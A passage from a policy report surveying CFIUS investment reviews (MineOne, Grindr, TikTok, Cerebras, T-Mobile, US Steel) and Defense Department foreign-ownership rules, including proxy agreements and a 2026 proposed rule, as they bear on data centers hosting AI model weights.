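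In Ralls, CFIUS stepped in after work on the sites had begun but before the wind farms were finished. It had a transaction to review because Ralls had bought companies with assets and contracts. Data center developers often set up a separate company for each site. A foreign investor that buys such a company before its data center is finished could face a similar order, and a model developer that had reserved space there would have to find it elsewhere.

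### MineOne's computers beside a missile base

The public case closest to a data center involved machines that mine bitcoin. In June 2022 MineOne, whose ultimate majority owners were Chinese nationals, bought about 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles. MineOne held the land through companies in the British Virgin Islands and Delaware, and did not file with CFIUS until the committee had investigated a tip from the public.

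Microsoft, which runs a data center next to the MineOne site, reportedly sent the tip. *CFIUS Authority and History* (Lower, 2024), a memo for Wyoming's legislature, cites a New York Times report that Microsoft warned the site could support "full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". The memo also describes a lawsuit by Bison Blockchain, the American company that first operated the site. Bison alleges that by the end of 2022 MineOne had replaced it with Chinese nationals and temporary workers. If so, the people with access to the machines changed without any new purchase of shares or land.

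In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell its property near an Air Force base in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The findings in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024) combine two concerns: the property's location, and specialized equipment, some of it foreign-made, that might be able to help with surveillance. CFIUS was worried about the threat the computers could pose to the base, not about data stored on them.

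CFIUS can accept a mitigation agreement only if the agreement is effective and the government can verify and monitor compliance. The Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024) reports that no agreement with MineOne could meet that standard, but does not explain why. The statement adds that companies' conduct can affect what CFIUS thinks is necessary, so MineOne's failure to file may have counted against the company.

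The order set several deadlines:

| Deadline | What MineOne had to do |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately | Stop all physical and "logical" access, which includes logging in remotely |
| Within 7 days | Put controls in place to enforce that ban |
| Every week | Certify that it was complying |
| Within 90 days | Remove its equipment and the improvements it had made |
| Within 120 days | Sell the property to a buyer that CFIUS did not oppose |

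Four days before the order, the American bitcoin company CleanSpark announced that it would buy this site and another in Cheyenne from MineOne for $18.75 million. In September, Jean (2024) reported in *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base Has New American* that CFIUS had approved the buyer and CleanSpark had completed the purchase.

For a company holding model weights, the order's ban on remote access would matter most, because a sale takes months and an owner with an administrator account can copy files in an afternoon. Even an immediate ban would have come late, because MineOne had owned the site for almost two years. An order like this could also hurt an innocent tenant. A developer renting space might keep its own servers, but it could not run them there after the host removed the power and cooling equipment.

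The rules on location also have gaps. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2022 the Treasury decided CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The Treasury has since added military bases to its list of sites near which CFIUS can review land purchases.

### Grindr and the limits of a forced sale

The case of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, shows how CFIUS has treated access to stored data. The Chinese gaming company Beijing Kunlun Tech bought about 60% of Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018, without a CFIUS review. Grindr held users' locations, private messages and, in many cases, HIV status. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to blackmail officials or locate soldiers.

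In 2019 Reuters reported that Kunlun, the Chinese owner of Grindr, had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans. That May, Kunlun told shareholders that it had agreed with CFIUS to sell Grindr by the end of June 2020. Until then, Grindr could not send sensitive data to anyone in China. Kunlun sold its stake of more than 98% to a group of investors for about $608 million, well over twice what it had paid.

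The sale did not require a presidential order, and Kunlun made a large profit on it. A forced sale is therefore a weak financial deterrent when the business has grown in value.

A sale also cannot recover data that has already been copied. If anyone at Kunlun had kept a copy of Grindr's database, the new owner could not have deleted it. Stolen model weights are just as hard to recover, although they go out of date, while a person's medical history can stay sensitive for life. CFIUS protects a host's tenants far better if it acts before the investor's staff get access.

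### TikTok from the 2020 order to the joint venture

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, after a CFIUS review, President Trump ordered ByteDance to undo the purchase. US officials feared that China's government could get Americans' data through ByteDance or use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to influence what they watched. The US government never enforced the order.

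ByteDance tried to keep ownership of TikTok by separating the app's American operations from the rest of the company. Under a plan called Project Texas, a US subsidiary would control American users' data, and the software company Oracle would store it and inspect the code. ByteDance also offered the government the power to suspend the app if it broke the agreement. US officials concluded that they could not adequately check compliance. FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, notes allegations that ByteDance employees still accessed American data and gave orders to staff in the United States (FDD 2026).

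In 2024, Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its US business. A sale qualified only if the president found that it also ended any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. In September 2025, Trump accepted a plan for a joint venture, and the deal closed in January 2026.

#### Who owns and governs the venture

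The shares in TikTok USDS Joint Venture are divided as follows, according to the memo to employees that Fortune (2025) reported:

| Owner | Stake | Director with a tie to that owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 15% | Kenneth Glueck |
| Silver Lake, a US private equity firm | 15% | Egon Durban |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% | David Scott |
| Other new investors | 5% | None publicly identified |
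| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% | Mark Dooley of Susquehanna |
| ByteDance | 19.9% | Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive |

The other two directors are Timothy Dattels, an adviser to the investment firm TPG, and Raul Fernandez, who runs the technology company DXC. TechInformed reports that under the White House's terms, ByteDance chooses one of the seven directors and has no seat on the security committee. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) lists the family office of Michael Dell, founder of the computer maker Dell, among the smaller investors.

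ByteDance and MGX together hold 34.9%, so Americans can own at most 65.1%. The affiliates' 30.1% is harder to classify because many of these investors may be American, but they or their affiliates also own part of ByteDance and so profit from its success. A graph that recorded only nationality would not show that tie.

Some of TikTok's American business stayed outside the venture. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes a memo that assigned some US employees to a separate company that ByteDance owns.

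#### Who holds and retrains the algorithm

TikTok's recommendation algorithm consists of trained models and code that choose which videos each person sees. ByteDance still owns the technology and licenses it to the joint venture, which keeps the American version in Oracle's cloud and retrains it on data from US users. Oracle also owns shares in the venture, has an executive on the venture's board, and is responsible for checking its security, so it inspects an arrangement from which it profits.

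The Justice Department accepted this separation in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act to the TikTok* (2026), which considered whether an older law still banned TikTok from government devices. That law covers apps that ByteDance, or a company "owned by" ByteDance, develops or provides. The lawyers concluded that "owned" means a controlling stake, so a 19.9% stake was not enough. They noted that nobody calls every shareholder of Meta its owner, and that the 2024 law allows foreign-adversary stakes below 20%. They also considered the objection that Congress wrote no similar exception into the older law, and acknowledged that this comparison alone could support either reading.

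The lawyers also decided that ByteDance had not "developed" the American app, because the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. This part of the opinion is weaker, because retraining changes the numbers a model has learned, but the venture can still depend on ByteDance for the code that trains and runs it. The evidence was a March 2026 letter from the venture's own general counsel. Because of the opinion, Vought told agencies in August that they could use TikTok on government devices (*Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026).

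Markey (2026), a US senator who opposed the 2024 law, argues in a letter to the venture that the license is the kind of relationship the law was meant to end. He asks whether ByteDance transferred the code once or will keep supplying updates, which models each company will train, and what data will return to ByteDance. The answers matter more than the size of ByteDance's stake, because a company that supplies updates may be able to change a model without using its voting rights.

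The venture says it will review ByteDance's source code. Markey cites a 2024 court declaration in which a Justice Department official said that TikTok has about two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Finishing in that time would mean reviewing about 1.8 million lines a day. The official also said that a review could not establish whether a feature would be used for commercial or malicious purposes. If ByteDance sends an urgent security patch, the venture must either install it quickly or leave users exposed while it looks for hidden changes.

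Investors in TikTok's competitors challenged the deal in court in March 2026. In their *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that ByteDance can still take Americans' data and influence what they see, and they ask to add a whistleblower to the case. The investors could gain from a ban. The deal's public terms are not enough to confirm or refute their allegations, because the license is private.

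In the TikTok case, a foreign company supplies the technology and a mostly American company holds it. The usual problem with frontier models is the reverse, since a US developer may place its weights with a host that has foreign owners. In both arrangements, someone has to check who can send software to the machines after the deal closes.

### Cerebras and its largest customer

The case of Cerebras, an American company that designs AI chips and runs computing services, shows how an investor can give up rights to get through a review. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, already held a small stake in Cerebras and agreed in 2024 to buy another $335 million of shares. G42 was also by far Cerebras's largest customer, accounting for 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, according to the prospectus Cerebras filed that September.

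US officials had worried about G42's past links to Chinese technology companies, and about whether advanced chips or know-how could reach China through G42. G42 said it had cut those links. CFIUS did not publish its own concerns about the Cerebras investment.

Cerebras and G42 filed a notice with CFIUS about G42's investment in Cerebras. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice because they believed CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. Their argument follows from the rule on minority stakes, which generally does not cover a small investor with no special rights. The matter still delayed Cerebras's public offering. In March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment, but did not publish any conditions.

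Taking away G42's votes did not limit its purchases. When a customer provides more than four-fifths of a company's revenue, managers will find it hard to refuse its requests for product changes, site visits or technical briefings. If a compute operator relied this heavily on revenue from an investor, non-voting shares would usefully limit the investor's power, but a tenant would also need a contract that keeps the investor away from the tenant's machines.

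Losing G42 in 2024 would also have left Cerebras short of money, and the next investor might have had worse ties. Losing Microsoft could have left CoreWeave short of money too.

### Aligned and DigitalBridge

Two recent purchases were of companies that own data centers. In October 2025, a group of investors agreed to buy all of Aligned Data Centers in a deal that valued the company at about $40 billion. The buyers were MGX, Global Infrastructure Partners, which belongs to the US asset manager BlackRock, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose members include BlackRock, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia. Aligned had about 50 campuses, with more than five gigawatts of capacity in operation or planned.

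MGX, which Abu Dhabi's state investment company Mubadala founded with G42, is the obvious foreign party. The announcement did not give MGX's percentage stake or board rights, which determine whether it is a passive investor or can help choose Aligned's managers. Microsoft and Nvidia's involvement may reassure a reviewer worried about government influence, but it could trouble a model developer that competes with Microsoft.

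In the second deal, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed in December 2025 to buy DigitalBridge for about $4 billion. DigitalBridge manages funds that invest in digital infrastructure, including the data center companies Switch, Vantage and DataBank. The funds' assets are worth far more than the purchase price because most of the money in them belongs to outside investors.

Because a fund's manager usually votes the fund's shares, SoftBank could gain influence over many hosts without buying shares in any of them directly. SoftBank is also a major investor in OpenAI, so a rival developer that rents space from a DigitalBridge company has reason to ask what SoftBank can learn as that company's new indirect owner. CFIUS may see little threat from the Japanese government, however, because Japan is a close US ally.

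The buyers expected the sale of Aligned to close in the first half of 2026 and the sale of DigitalBridge in the second half, after regulators had approved them. CFIUS does not announce clearances, so a tenant would not know from a completed sale whether CFIUS had imposed conditions on the new owners. A tenant that needs this information has to include a right to it in the lease before the building is sold.

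CFIUS reviews Gulf investors often enough to have developed a regular approach. Kirkland & Ellis reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices in 2025, behind only China and Japan. Outsiders cannot tell how many involved computing or what conditions CFIUS attached.

### T-Mobile's breach of its agreement

A company can break a mitigation agreement even when its foreign owner is from a friendly country. T-Mobile US, whose main shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a mitigation agreement with the US government in 2018 as part of its planned merger with Sprint. In August 2024, CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for breaking it, the largest CFIUS had ever imposed.

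CFIUS found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. T-Mobile also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's efforts to investigate and limit the damage. The company blamed technical problems that occurred while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data never left the law enforcement community. CFIUS nevertheless concluded that the violations harmed national security.

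The breach arose from an ordinary change to the computer systems, and nobody suggested that Deutsche Telekom had ordered the breach. Hosts routinely make such changes as they add machines, merge networks and move tenants. An agreement that restricts a foreign owner's logins may stop working when an engineer copies old account permissions to a new system. Inspectors who read only the company's written policies could miss the mistake.

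The penalty also came about three years after the events and equaled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue. The penalty may still have hurt, since a company can lose government business after a public finding against it. But if model weights were stolen, a fine three years later would help the developer little. Independent access logs and immediate alerts would help more.

CFIUS has disclosed little enforcement since then. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the committee's report for 2024 described four penalties for breached agreements and one for false statements in a notice, while its report for 2025 disclosed none. The firm warns against reading this as a softer policy, because government shutdowns disrupted CFIUS's work and the committee was still investigating possible violations. With so few penalties disclosed, outsiders have little recent evidence of how well companies comply.

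### The golden share in US Steel

The US government obtained a stronger remedy, a veto of its own, in the sale of US Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel. Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy the whole company for about $14 billion. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, saying that foreign ownership could put the domestic steel supply at risk. President Trump reopened the review and allowed the purchase that June under a national security agreement.

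The agreement gave the government a golden share, a single share with special powers but no right to profits. US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants before agreed dates. The government can also appoint one independent director. US Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump personally during his presidency, and afterward to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

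The government soon used the threat of a veto. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after the administration objected. The golden share allowed the government to refuse permission, whereas an ordinary mitigation agreement might have required it to prove a breach and seek a penalty.

A similar share in a compute operator could let the government veto a sale, the transfer of protected machines abroad or the replacement of the security chief. It would be especially useful if a new owner wanted to shut down capacity that public services depend on. But a veto works only on decisions that the company submits for approval. It would not stop an insider from copying model weights, so the government would still need people and equipment to monitor the site.

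The government can also use a golden share for purposes other than national security. The dispute over Granite City was about jobs and production, and a government with the same power over a host might favor one AI developer over another when capacity was short. Kirkland & Ellis warns against treating the US Steel deal as a template, because it followed public political conflict, litigation and a change of president. Few data center deals are likely to get that much attention, and a foreign investor may abandon a deal rather than accept a permanent government veto.

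## FOCI agreements for companies that do classified work

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply when a company seeks a contract for classified government work, whereas a CFIUS review starts with a purchase. A company can therefore fall under the FOCI rules even if its foreign owner bought it decades ago.

### The facility clearance

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information. The clearance is the government's decision that the company can handle classified information up to a certain level. Employees who see the information need personal clearances too. To apply for a facility clearance, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that a contract requires the access.

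The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes most of these decisions. It acts for the defense department and 35 other agencies, and oversees an estimated 90% to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

A company under FOCI cannot get a facility clearance until it accepts measures that address the foreign tie. DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. As in CFIUS's test for control, the power counts even if the foreign interest never uses it.

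Foreign ties can also develop after DCSA clears a company. DCSA can then invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from receiving new classified contracts or material while it fixes the problem. If the company does not fix it, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

A foreign takeover of a cleared company may need approval under both CFIUS and FOCI rules. The two reviews run in parallel, and *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers, points out that CFIUS clearance does not settle the FOCI review.

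### What a company must report on the SF 328

Companies disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. Several of its ten questions have no minimum amount for disclosure.

| Subject | When the company must answer yes |
| --- | --- |
| Foreign shareholders | A foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of shares, directly or indirectly |
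| Holdings abroad | The company owns 10% or more of a foreign business |
| Managers | Any director or senior manager is not a US citizen |
| Control | A foreign person can control board appointments or other decisions |
| Contracts | The company has any agreement with a foreign person |
| Debt | The company owes a foreign person anything |
| Revenue | One foreign person supplies 5% or more of revenue or net income, or all foreign persons together supply 30% or more |
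| Unnamed shareholders | Nominees or brokers hold 10% or more of any class of voting shares without identifying the beneficial owner |
| Outside posts | A director or senior manager works or consults for a foreign person |
| Anything else | Another factor could give a foreign person control or influence |

The thresholds can be this low because answering yes only leads to an inquiry. Most large companies have a foreign supplier or lender. Listed companies usually have to answer yes about unnamed shareholders, because brokers hold most investors' stock in the brokers' own names.

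The SF 328 covers some ties that fall outside CFIUS's rule on minority stakes. If Cerebras had applied for a facility clearance in 2024, it would have had to report that G42 supplied more than four-fifths of its revenue, even after G42 gave up its voting rights.

A cleared company must update the form when its answers change in an important way. It must also tell DCSA when it begins to negotiate a takeover by a foreign buyer, so that the company and DCSA can agree on protective measures before the deal closes.

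### The factors that DCSA weighs

The governing rule, section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists eight factors:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets;
- any record of enforcement against unauthorized technology transfer;
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts;
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see;
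- the source, nature and extent of the foreign tie, traced up to the ultimate parent;
- security and information-sharing agreements between the United States and the owner's country;
- ownership or control by a foreign government;
- any other sign that foreign interests could control or influence the company.

DCSA weighs these factors together, without a formula. As in a CFIUS review, who the owner is can matter more than the size of the stake.

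The size of a stake still matters somewhat. A minority stake counts as substantial if it exceeds 5% of the ownership or 10% of the votes, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018). DCSA also looks at business, legal and intelligence information about the owner, some of it classified, so a company may not learn everything that counted against it.

### From board resolutions to voting trusts

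DCSA can choose from several measures, which get stricter as the foreign owner's power increases. The table follows DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Measure | Foreign owner's position | What the owner keeps | Access to the most sensitive secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | Too few votes to appoint a director | Votes and profits | No extra limit |
| Security control agreement | Can appoint a director but does not effectively own or control the company | Votes, profits and board representation | No extra limit |
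| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Votes, profits and a minority of the board | May need separate approval |
| Proxy agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Profits, legal title and a say in a few major decisions | No extra limit |
| Voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | Profits and a say in a few major decisions | No extra limit |

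A board resolution is the lightest measure. In DCSA's example, a British citizen owns 10% of the voting stock, which is not enough to appoint a director. The board passes a resolution identifying the foreign shareholder and the stake, and certifying that the shareholder will not have access to classified information or hold a post that could affect classified work. The company confirms every year that the resolution still applies. No independent director checks this, so the measure depends heavily on the company's own managers.

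In DCSA's example of a security control agreement, a Danish corporation holds 25% of a company's votes and has the right to appoint a director. That director can take part in ordinary business but not in classified matters. The company must add at least one outside director, a government-approved US citizen with no earlier tie to the company or its foreign owner. It must also set up a security committee and follow most of the procedures of a special security agreement.

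In both examples, the right to appoint a director matters more than the percentage owned. A 10% shareholder with a contractual right to a board seat would normally require the stricter agreement.

GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) notes that the agency can also address foreign ties other than share ownership by requiring a company to end a loan agreement or pay off a foreign debt. The report also describes a limited facility clearance, which leaves the foreign owner in full control but restricts the company to a particular contract. This clearance is available only if the owner's government has an industrial security agreement with the United States.

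A majority owner usually has to accept a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust. A special security agreement suits an owner that wants to help run the business. Under the other two, the owner gives its voting rights to approved US citizens.

### How a special security agreement works

#### The board

A company under a special security agreement has inside directors, who represent the foreign owner, and outside directors, who must outnumber them. The board also includes officer/directors, who are company managers with US citizenship and security clearances. DCSA's usual board structure has three outside directors, one or two officer/directors and one or two inside directors.

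The outside directors do not always have a majority. On a board of seven with two inside directors and two officer/directors, the three outside directors need the vote of one officer/director. The officer/directors are managers with clearances and legal duties under the agreement, but their careers may depend on satisfying the owner.

The inside directors do not need clearances, and they can vote on budgets, products and acquisitions. The owner keeps its rights as a shareholder, while the outside directors monitor how it uses them. The agreement therefore protects classified and export-controlled information without making the company independent of its owner.

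#### The government security committee

The outside directors and officer/directors form a permanent committee of the board, called the government security committee. Inside directors cannot join it. The committee makes sure the company has policies to protect classified and export-controlled information and promptly investigates and reports violations. Two employees advise the committee: the facility security officer, who runs the security program, and the technology control officer, who handles export-controlled material.

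#### Plans for technology, communications and shared services

Several written plans apply the agreement to daily work:

| Plan | What it controls |
| --- | --- |
| Technology control plan | Which rooms, files and equipment foreign staff and visitors can reach, and how badges, locks and escorts keep them from the rest |
| Electronic communications plan | Email, telephone, video calls and network links between the company and its owner |
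| Affiliated operations plan | Services that the company shares with its owner, such as payroll, legal advice or computer support |
| Facilities location plan | How the company stays physically separate if it works in or near the owner's premises |

Suppose a French engineering group buys an American company that writes classified radar software, and wants to run the company's payroll and move its email to the group's servers in Paris. DCSA would probably refuse the email plan, because the group's administrators could read messages about classified work. It might accept the payroll service if the records did not reveal who worked on which classified project. The committee would have to certify the arrangement and watch for changes.

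Visits need controls too, because a conversation on site leaves no network record. The government security committee decides how much notice the owner's staff must give before a routine business visit. After giving that notice, an engineer from Paris could come to discuss the sales forecast but would need an escort near the radar laboratory.

#### Annual reviews and renewal

The company sends DCSA a compliance report each year, with certifications from the committee and the outside directors. These reports can describe breaches, reorganizations and changes in security procedures. DCSA then meets the people responsible for the agreement. Defense Department guidance also calls for a security review of the site every 12 months, compared with every 18 months for cleared sites with no foreign owner to guard against and no classified material on site. The agreement expires after five years, so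 DCSA has a regular chance to change the terms.

#### Approval for the most sensitive information

A special security agreement does not automatically give a company access to proscribed information, which covers top secret material, intelligence sources and methods, special access programs, government encryption systems and nuclear weapons data. The agency that awards the contract may first have to make a national interest determination, a finding that releasing the information to the company will not harm national security. In some cases other agencies must also agree, such as the Energy Department for nuclear weapons data.

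The determination can delay a contract, and the company may lose work to a competitor that does not need one. Since October 2020, Congress has exempted companies under special security agreements if all their parent companies are in certain allied countries, currently Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The radar company in the example would still need the determination because its owner is French.

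### What GAO found in 2005, 2018 and 2026

The number of companies under FOCI agreements has been hard to establish. In 1996, GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* counted 54 companies under special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts. In June 2017, about 630 of more than 12,000 cleared facilities had mitigation agreements. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one company can own several facilities and the later figure may include lighter measures than those counted in 1996. GAO's 2026 report does not break the total down by type of agreement either.

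In 2005 the responsible agency, then called the Defense Security Service, could not produce a total. It tracked the three strictest types of agreement centrally but kept records of the others on paper in its field offices. GAO also found that the agency relied on companies to report their own foreign ties and did not record how long they took to do so.

GAO's auditors examined 27 company files and found several long delays. One company waited 21 months to report a subcontract with a foreign business. Another hired a foreign president, and the agency learned of it nine months later from the company's website. At a third, a foreign national had sat on the board for 15 months before the auditors noticed. GAO also found that one company seemed to have kept its access to classified information for at least six months after a foreign takeover without an agreement. A sample this small can't show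 how common such failures were.

The defense department said its process was adequate and rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations in full, but it later made many of the changes. In 2008 the agency set up a headquarters group to analyze foreign ties, and it began circulating a weekly summary of business deals so that field staff could spot takeovers without waiting for a company to report them. Department of Defense (2014) issued a rule on how it would evaluate and mitigate FOCI.

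These changes made foreign ties easier to find, but the agency still could not inspect enough sites. GAO reported in 2018 that about 60% of cleared facilities did not receive a security review in fiscal 2016. In fiscal 2023, DCSA completed 3,618 of the 9,611 reviews due, or about 38%. It completed 4,692 reviews in fiscal 2024 and 4,634 in fiscal 2025.

Many of the missed reviews were probably at less risky sites. DCSA treats a foreign-owned facility that has gone more than 18 months without a review as a key risk, and staff in nine of GAO's 12 focus groups named foreign ownership among the factors they use to plan their work. Even so, 18 months is six months longer than the normal interval between reviews of such facilities.

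DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more security vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. In eight of the focus groups, staff said that visits were critical because some failures do not show up in documents or remote checks.

DCSA is limited mainly by its staffing and computer systems. In 2023 it asked for hundreds of additional field staff, but the Defense Department had not acted on the request by September 2025. DCSA's computer system, the National Industrial Security System (NISS), is slow and often unavailable. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve a change of ownership in NISS and that a company can submit only one change at a time. An ownership chart may therefore be out of date by the time DCSA approves it.

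All this evidence concerns how well the agency carries out its checks. GAO's reports from 2005, 2018 and 2026 do not establish how often a foreign owner obtained secrets despite an agreement. A low number of known cases would be hard to interpret, because an agency that fails to carry out most of its inspections will also fail to detect some breaches.

### The 2026 proposal for unclassified contracts

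DCSA currently examines FOCI only when a contractor needs access to classified information, as McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) explains. A company can therefore do valuable unclassified work for the military without telling DCSA who owns it. In a 2019 law, Congress ordered the defense department to close this gap. The department adopted an internal policy in May 2024 that assigned the ownership reviews to DCSA, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards*.

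On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) proposed to put these checks into contracts. The rule would cover contractors and subcontractors at every level if their contracts are worth more than $5 million.

| Time | What the company must do |
| --- | --- |
| Before bidding | File the SF 328 and contact details for its beneficial owners in NISS |
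| Before the award | Have an "eligible" status in NISS and agree to any mitigation measures |
| Before awarding a subcontract above $5 million | Ensure that the subcontractor is eligible too |
| Within 90 days of the award or of a newly identified risk | Put the measures into effect |
| Within 3 business days of learning of a change that may create FOCI | Report the new owner and any steps taken |
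| Within 10 business days of a risk warning from DCSA | Start a plan of action and confirm that it will comply |

The contracting officer would also have to check the company's status before extending or modifying a contract. A company that had won a contract could therefore be denied an extension after a change of shareholders.

The Defense Department's proposed rule for unclassified contracts does not explain how FOCI mitigation would work without classified information, according to Clifford Chance's *DoD Proposed Rule Brings FOCI Reporting & Mitigation to Unclassified Contracts* (2026). DCSA could not simply reuse the special security agreement, which depends on directors with security clearances. A company with no classified work normally has no basis for getting those clearances. Limits on visits, logins and shared computer services would be easier to apply to such a company.

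#### The commercial exemption

The proposed rule exempts contracts for commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract could endanger national security because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes". Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026) therefore warns that commercial contractors cannot assume they are exempt. The proposed rule does not define the quoted phrase, and DoD had not chosen the official when it published the proposal.

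#### The estimate of 37,740 companies

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57% of them small businesses. Pillsbury calls this a nearly 20-fold expansion, which implies that DCSA reviewed about 2,000 before.

The estimate is rough. An average of 3,774 companies a year won relevant contracts above $5 million, and the department multiplied that number by an assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per winner. The result includes five subcontractors for each losing bidder but leaves out the bidders themselves, who would add about 7,500. It also counts a subcontractor again for each additional bidder it works for, and assumes that every subcontract exceeds $5 million. The true number could be much lower, although a broad decision to include commercial contracts would raise it.

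#### Objections from industry

CODSIA (2026), a council of eight industry associations, supports the aim of the proposal but fears that slow DCSA reviews could delay awards or interrupt work already under way, even when DCSA has found no risk. CODSIA wants contracts to go ahead when a company has filed on time and DCSA has found no risk that cannot be mitigated. It also asks for a trial period and published time limits for reviews.

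Another objection is that a main contractor would have to ensure that its subcontractors stay eligible, but it generally cannot see their ownership filings in NISS or change how they are run. PSC, which represents service contractors and belongs to CODSIA, also warns of barriers for subcontractors. Lawyers and trade groups quoted in Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* consider the commercial exemption unclear.

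These groups represent companies that would bear the cost, but GAO's findings support their concern about capacity. DCSA added 76 industrial security staff in fiscal 2025, 42 of them at headquarters and partly for this new task. It is also replacing NISS. DCSA expected the part of the new system that handles the new reviews to start operating in early 2026, and the last part is due in fiscal 2028. Reading an ownership form takes less time than inspecting a site, so DCSA could process far more forms each year than the 4,634 inspections it conducts. Checking whether a company has followed its mitigation plan would be harder to do remotely.

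The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and the department received 36 comments. Covington expected a final rule before the end of the year in *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), but the department does not appear to have issued one by early December. Until it does, contractors have no new duties under the proposal.

#### Cloud and data center contracts

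A host that needs access to classified information to perform a government contract must already have a facility clearance, whatever the contract is worth. The proposed rule would matter for unclassified defense work above $5 million.

Ordinary cloud services would usually be exempt, because the provider sells the same service to commercial customers. A data center that a company builds and runs to the military's specifications is less likely to count as commercial, so its operator would probably have to file an SF 328.

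The rule could also cover a host that has no direct contract with the department. Suppose a developer wins a $50 million defense contract for a custom model and pays a host $8 million for machines reserved for that work. If the developer's contract is not a commercial purchase, the host would probably count as a subcontractor and need eligible status before the developer could sign. If the developer ran the model on capacity it already rented for all its customers, the lease might not count as a subcontract.

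The senior official could bring commercial cloud contracts under the rule by deciding that they involve sensitive data or systems. CODSIA has asked whether the official would make that decision for each contract or for a whole category of services. A decision covering all cloud services would extend ownership checks to many more hosts, but only for their defense work.

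## Proxy boards and voting trusts

Under a proxy agreement, a foreign owner keeps its shares and profits, while government-approved US citizens vote those shares and sit on the company's board. DCSA publishes a template, *Proxy Agreement with Respect to Capital Stock of (Company)*, and adapts it to each case. The Defense Department, the company, the proxy holders and the foreign owners up to the ultimate parent sign the agreement.

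### How proxy holders get and lose their posts

The template requires at least three proxy holders. Each must be a US citizen who lives in the United States, qualifies for a security clearance, and has had no earlier job, contract or financial tie with the company or its foreign owner. The owner nominates the first group, and DCSA must approve them.

The owner has less say over their successors. When a proxy holder leaves, the others nominate a replacement, and the owner may not suggest anyone. The owner has 20 days to veto the nominee and need not give a reason. If it vetoes three nominees in a row, the third can still take the post with DCSA's approval, unless the owner appeals with reasonable cause. The owner can choose proxy holders itself only if none remain, in which case it appoints two and they nominate a third.

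The owner can remove a proxy holder for gross negligence or willful misconduct after giving DCSA 20 days' notice. The owner needs DCSA's permission to remove a proxy holder for breaching the agreement, for example by failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests.

Proxy holders negotiate their pay with the owner, and the company pays them. The terms stay fixed while the proxy holders serve, so the owner can't use pay to reward or punish a vote. The company and the owner must cover legal claims against proxy holders, except those involving gross negligence or willful misconduct.

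### The votes they receive and the decisions the owner keeps

Proxy holders vote the shares as if they owned them. They all become directors and can appoint or dismiss the rest of the board. The owner keeps a say in a few decisions that could destroy or give away its investment.

| Decision | Who decides under the template |
| --- | --- |
| Electing directors | Proxy holders |
| Changing the bylaws or the amount of stock | Proxy holders |
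| Pledging assets to raise working capital or pay for improvements | Proxy holders |
| Pledging assets for any other purpose | Proxy holders, with the owner's consent |
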